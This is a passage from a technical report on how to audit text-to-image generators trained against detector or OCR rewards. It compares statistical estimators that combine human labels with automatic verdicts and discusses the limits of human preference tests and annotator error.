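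But 100 labels give only rough values for $t$ and $f$. Saaro and colleagues use Bayesian classify-and-count, which treats $p$, $t$ and $f$ as uncertain. The method uses the human labels to determine which values of each are plausible, then gives more weight to combinations that would produce the number of passes observed in the automatic verdicts. The resulting range for $p$ includes the uncertainty about the detector.

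To measure what the automatic verdicts contributed, they calculated how many extra human labels would have given the same precision.

| Judge | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Stable Cascade | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 111 | 82 | 270 |
| YOLOv8 | 69 | 14 | 114 |
| LLaVA | 39 | −33 | 117 |

Even in the best case, 9,900 automatic verdicts provided only as much information as 270 human ones. The negative value means that adding LLaVA's verdicts made the estimate less certain. *The RAT* (2026), which tests language-model judges on question answering, likewise finds that when a judge often accepts wrong answers, even a large number of its verdicts can't replace a modest number of human labels.

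Prediction-powered inference, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, avoids estimating $t$ and $f$ separately. It takes the average automatic verdict on all $N$ images and adds the average difference between the human verdict $h$ and the automatic verdict $a$ on $n$ randomly chosen ones:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - a_j)$$

Verdicts are 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In the DETR example, the detector made 6 false acceptances and 4 false rejections in 100 images, so the correction is −2 points and the estimate is 60.7%. The margin of error is about 6 points, compared with about 10 for the human labels alone. If the developer has oversampled some groups, they have to calculate the correction within each group and weight it by the group's size.

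The method helps only if the difference $h - a$ varies less than the human verdict does, and this advantage almost disappears after successful training. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, people would reject about 8% and disagree with the detector on about 7%. Combining 100 human labels with the detector's verdicts would then be only about as informative as 108 human labels alone. A developer auditing a generator with a score near 95% therefore needs to pay for almost as many human labels as they would without the detector.

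The labels must also come from the generator under test. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, YOLOv8 accepted 10 of 39 wrong images and rejected 5 of 61 correct ones. On FLUX.1-dev, it accepted 3 of 35 wrong images and rejected 9 of 65 correct ones. The counts are small, but they suggest that error rates can differ between generators even when neither was trained against YOLOv8. A correction calculated before training against the detector may be badly wrong afterwards.

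### Human tests of trained generators

In most human tests of generators trained on detector or OCR rewards, people choose the better of two images. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, expert evaluators compared images for aesthetics, quality and agreement with the prompt. Among generators trained with an OCR reward, they preferred Adv-GRPO to Flow-GRPO on all three criteria. They also preferred the starting generator to Flow-GRPO for aesthetics and quality, which is more direct evidence that ordinary OCR training had damaged the images.

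It's unclear how precise these results are, because the main text describes 12,000 judgments by 12 experts, while the appendix describes 100 questions with three experts each, or 300 judgments. A 70% preference would have a margin of error of about 5 points if all 300 judgments were for a single comparison, or about 16 points if they were spread over all ten. The margin would be larger still because several people judged the same images.

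In *GRPO-Guard*'s 100 comparisons per reward, evaluators clearly preferred the paper's own method for image quality and overall quality, but the paper claims no such advantage for agreement with the prompt. Both images in each comparison came from trained generators, so the result shows which training method did less damage, but not how either compares with the starting generator.

Some human tests are much smaller. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), one author compared images for 30 prompts. A test this small could reveal a large difference in appearance, but one person's preferences may not match other people's, and an author may recognise which method made an image.

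Pairwise preference can't measure false acceptances, where the detector accepts an image that doesn't fit its prompt. Suppose two trained generators both draw a striped sock for "a photo of a dog right of a tie". The evaluator picks the more attractive sock, and the result doesn't record that the tie is missing. A generator could win 85% of comparisons whether 20% or 90% of its images fit their prompts. The developer can fix this by asking evaluators first whether each image fits its prompt, and then which image is better.

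None of the studies described here, including the detailed tests by Zhang and Liu, compares the detector's results with blind human checks of each prompt clause, using the same prompts before and after detector-based training. Such a comparison could measure false acceptances directly, and a few hundred images from each version of the generator would be enough to detect a large rise.

### Where people fail

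Human errors matter most when the fault is rare. In the GenEval 2 study, three annotators agreed on about 85% of images, which is what we would expect if each independently gave a wrong answer 5.2% of the time. If one such annotator checked a set in which 2% of the images were wrong, about 5.1% of the set would be correct images marked as wrong, and 1.9% would be wrong images marked as wrong. Nearly three-quarters of the reported faults would therefore be mistakes.

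A majority vote of three annotators would reduce the error rate to about 0.8% if their mistakes were independent. In practice, mistakes cluster on images that are hard to judge, so the improvement is smaller. One annotator per image may be enough to estimate a score of 40%, but a developer looking for a fault that appears in 2% of images should have at least two more people check every image the first annotator marks as wrong, plus a sample of those marked as correct.

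Tired auditors miss more faults, especially after seeing hundreds of correct images. Short sessions help, and showing the images in random order keeps tired judgments from falling mostly on one generator. The developer can also insert images with known faults to estimate how many faults auditors miss. If auditors catch 80 of 100 inserted faults and report a fault rate of 4% in the other images, the true rate is probably nearer 5%, provided the inserted faults are as hard to see as the real ones and false alarms are rare.

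A person who reads a sign for its meaning can miss an extra bar on an E, much as an OCR engine does. To catch small faults in lettering, auditors should compare enlarged crops of single characters with a normal example of each. For Chinese text, they need to read the language well enough to notice a missing stroke. They should then look at the whole image, because a perfectly formed word can still be far too large for its sign.

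Even careful people disagree about ambiguous prompts. Kamath and colleagues tell annotators to use their best judgment when, for example, a train could be above a table or to its right, or an apple could be black or very dark purple. An audit can add "unclear" as an answer and report its share separately, so that these images don't count as detector or generator errors.

Sometimes an audit's result depends on the instructions given to the auditors. Kamath and colleagues count one object as "above" another if it is higher either in the scene or on the flat image, whereas Ghosh and colleagues considered only the flat image. The newer rule would accept many of the pictures of a book lying on a laptop that Flow-GRPO training replaced, as long as the laptop is recognisable. The developer should settle such definitions before anyone sees the images, and base them on what users of the generator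 are likely to mean.

Auditors who judge images one at a time can't detect lost variety, even if every judgment is correct, because a generator that draws the same correct dog and tie from every seed would pass every time. They need to compare sets of images for the same prompt, for example eight from the starting generator and eight from the trained one, without knowing which is which. They can say which set is more varied and count how many images in each have overlapping objects, a cluttered background or an unusual viewpoint. The developer should build both sets only from images that people accepted.
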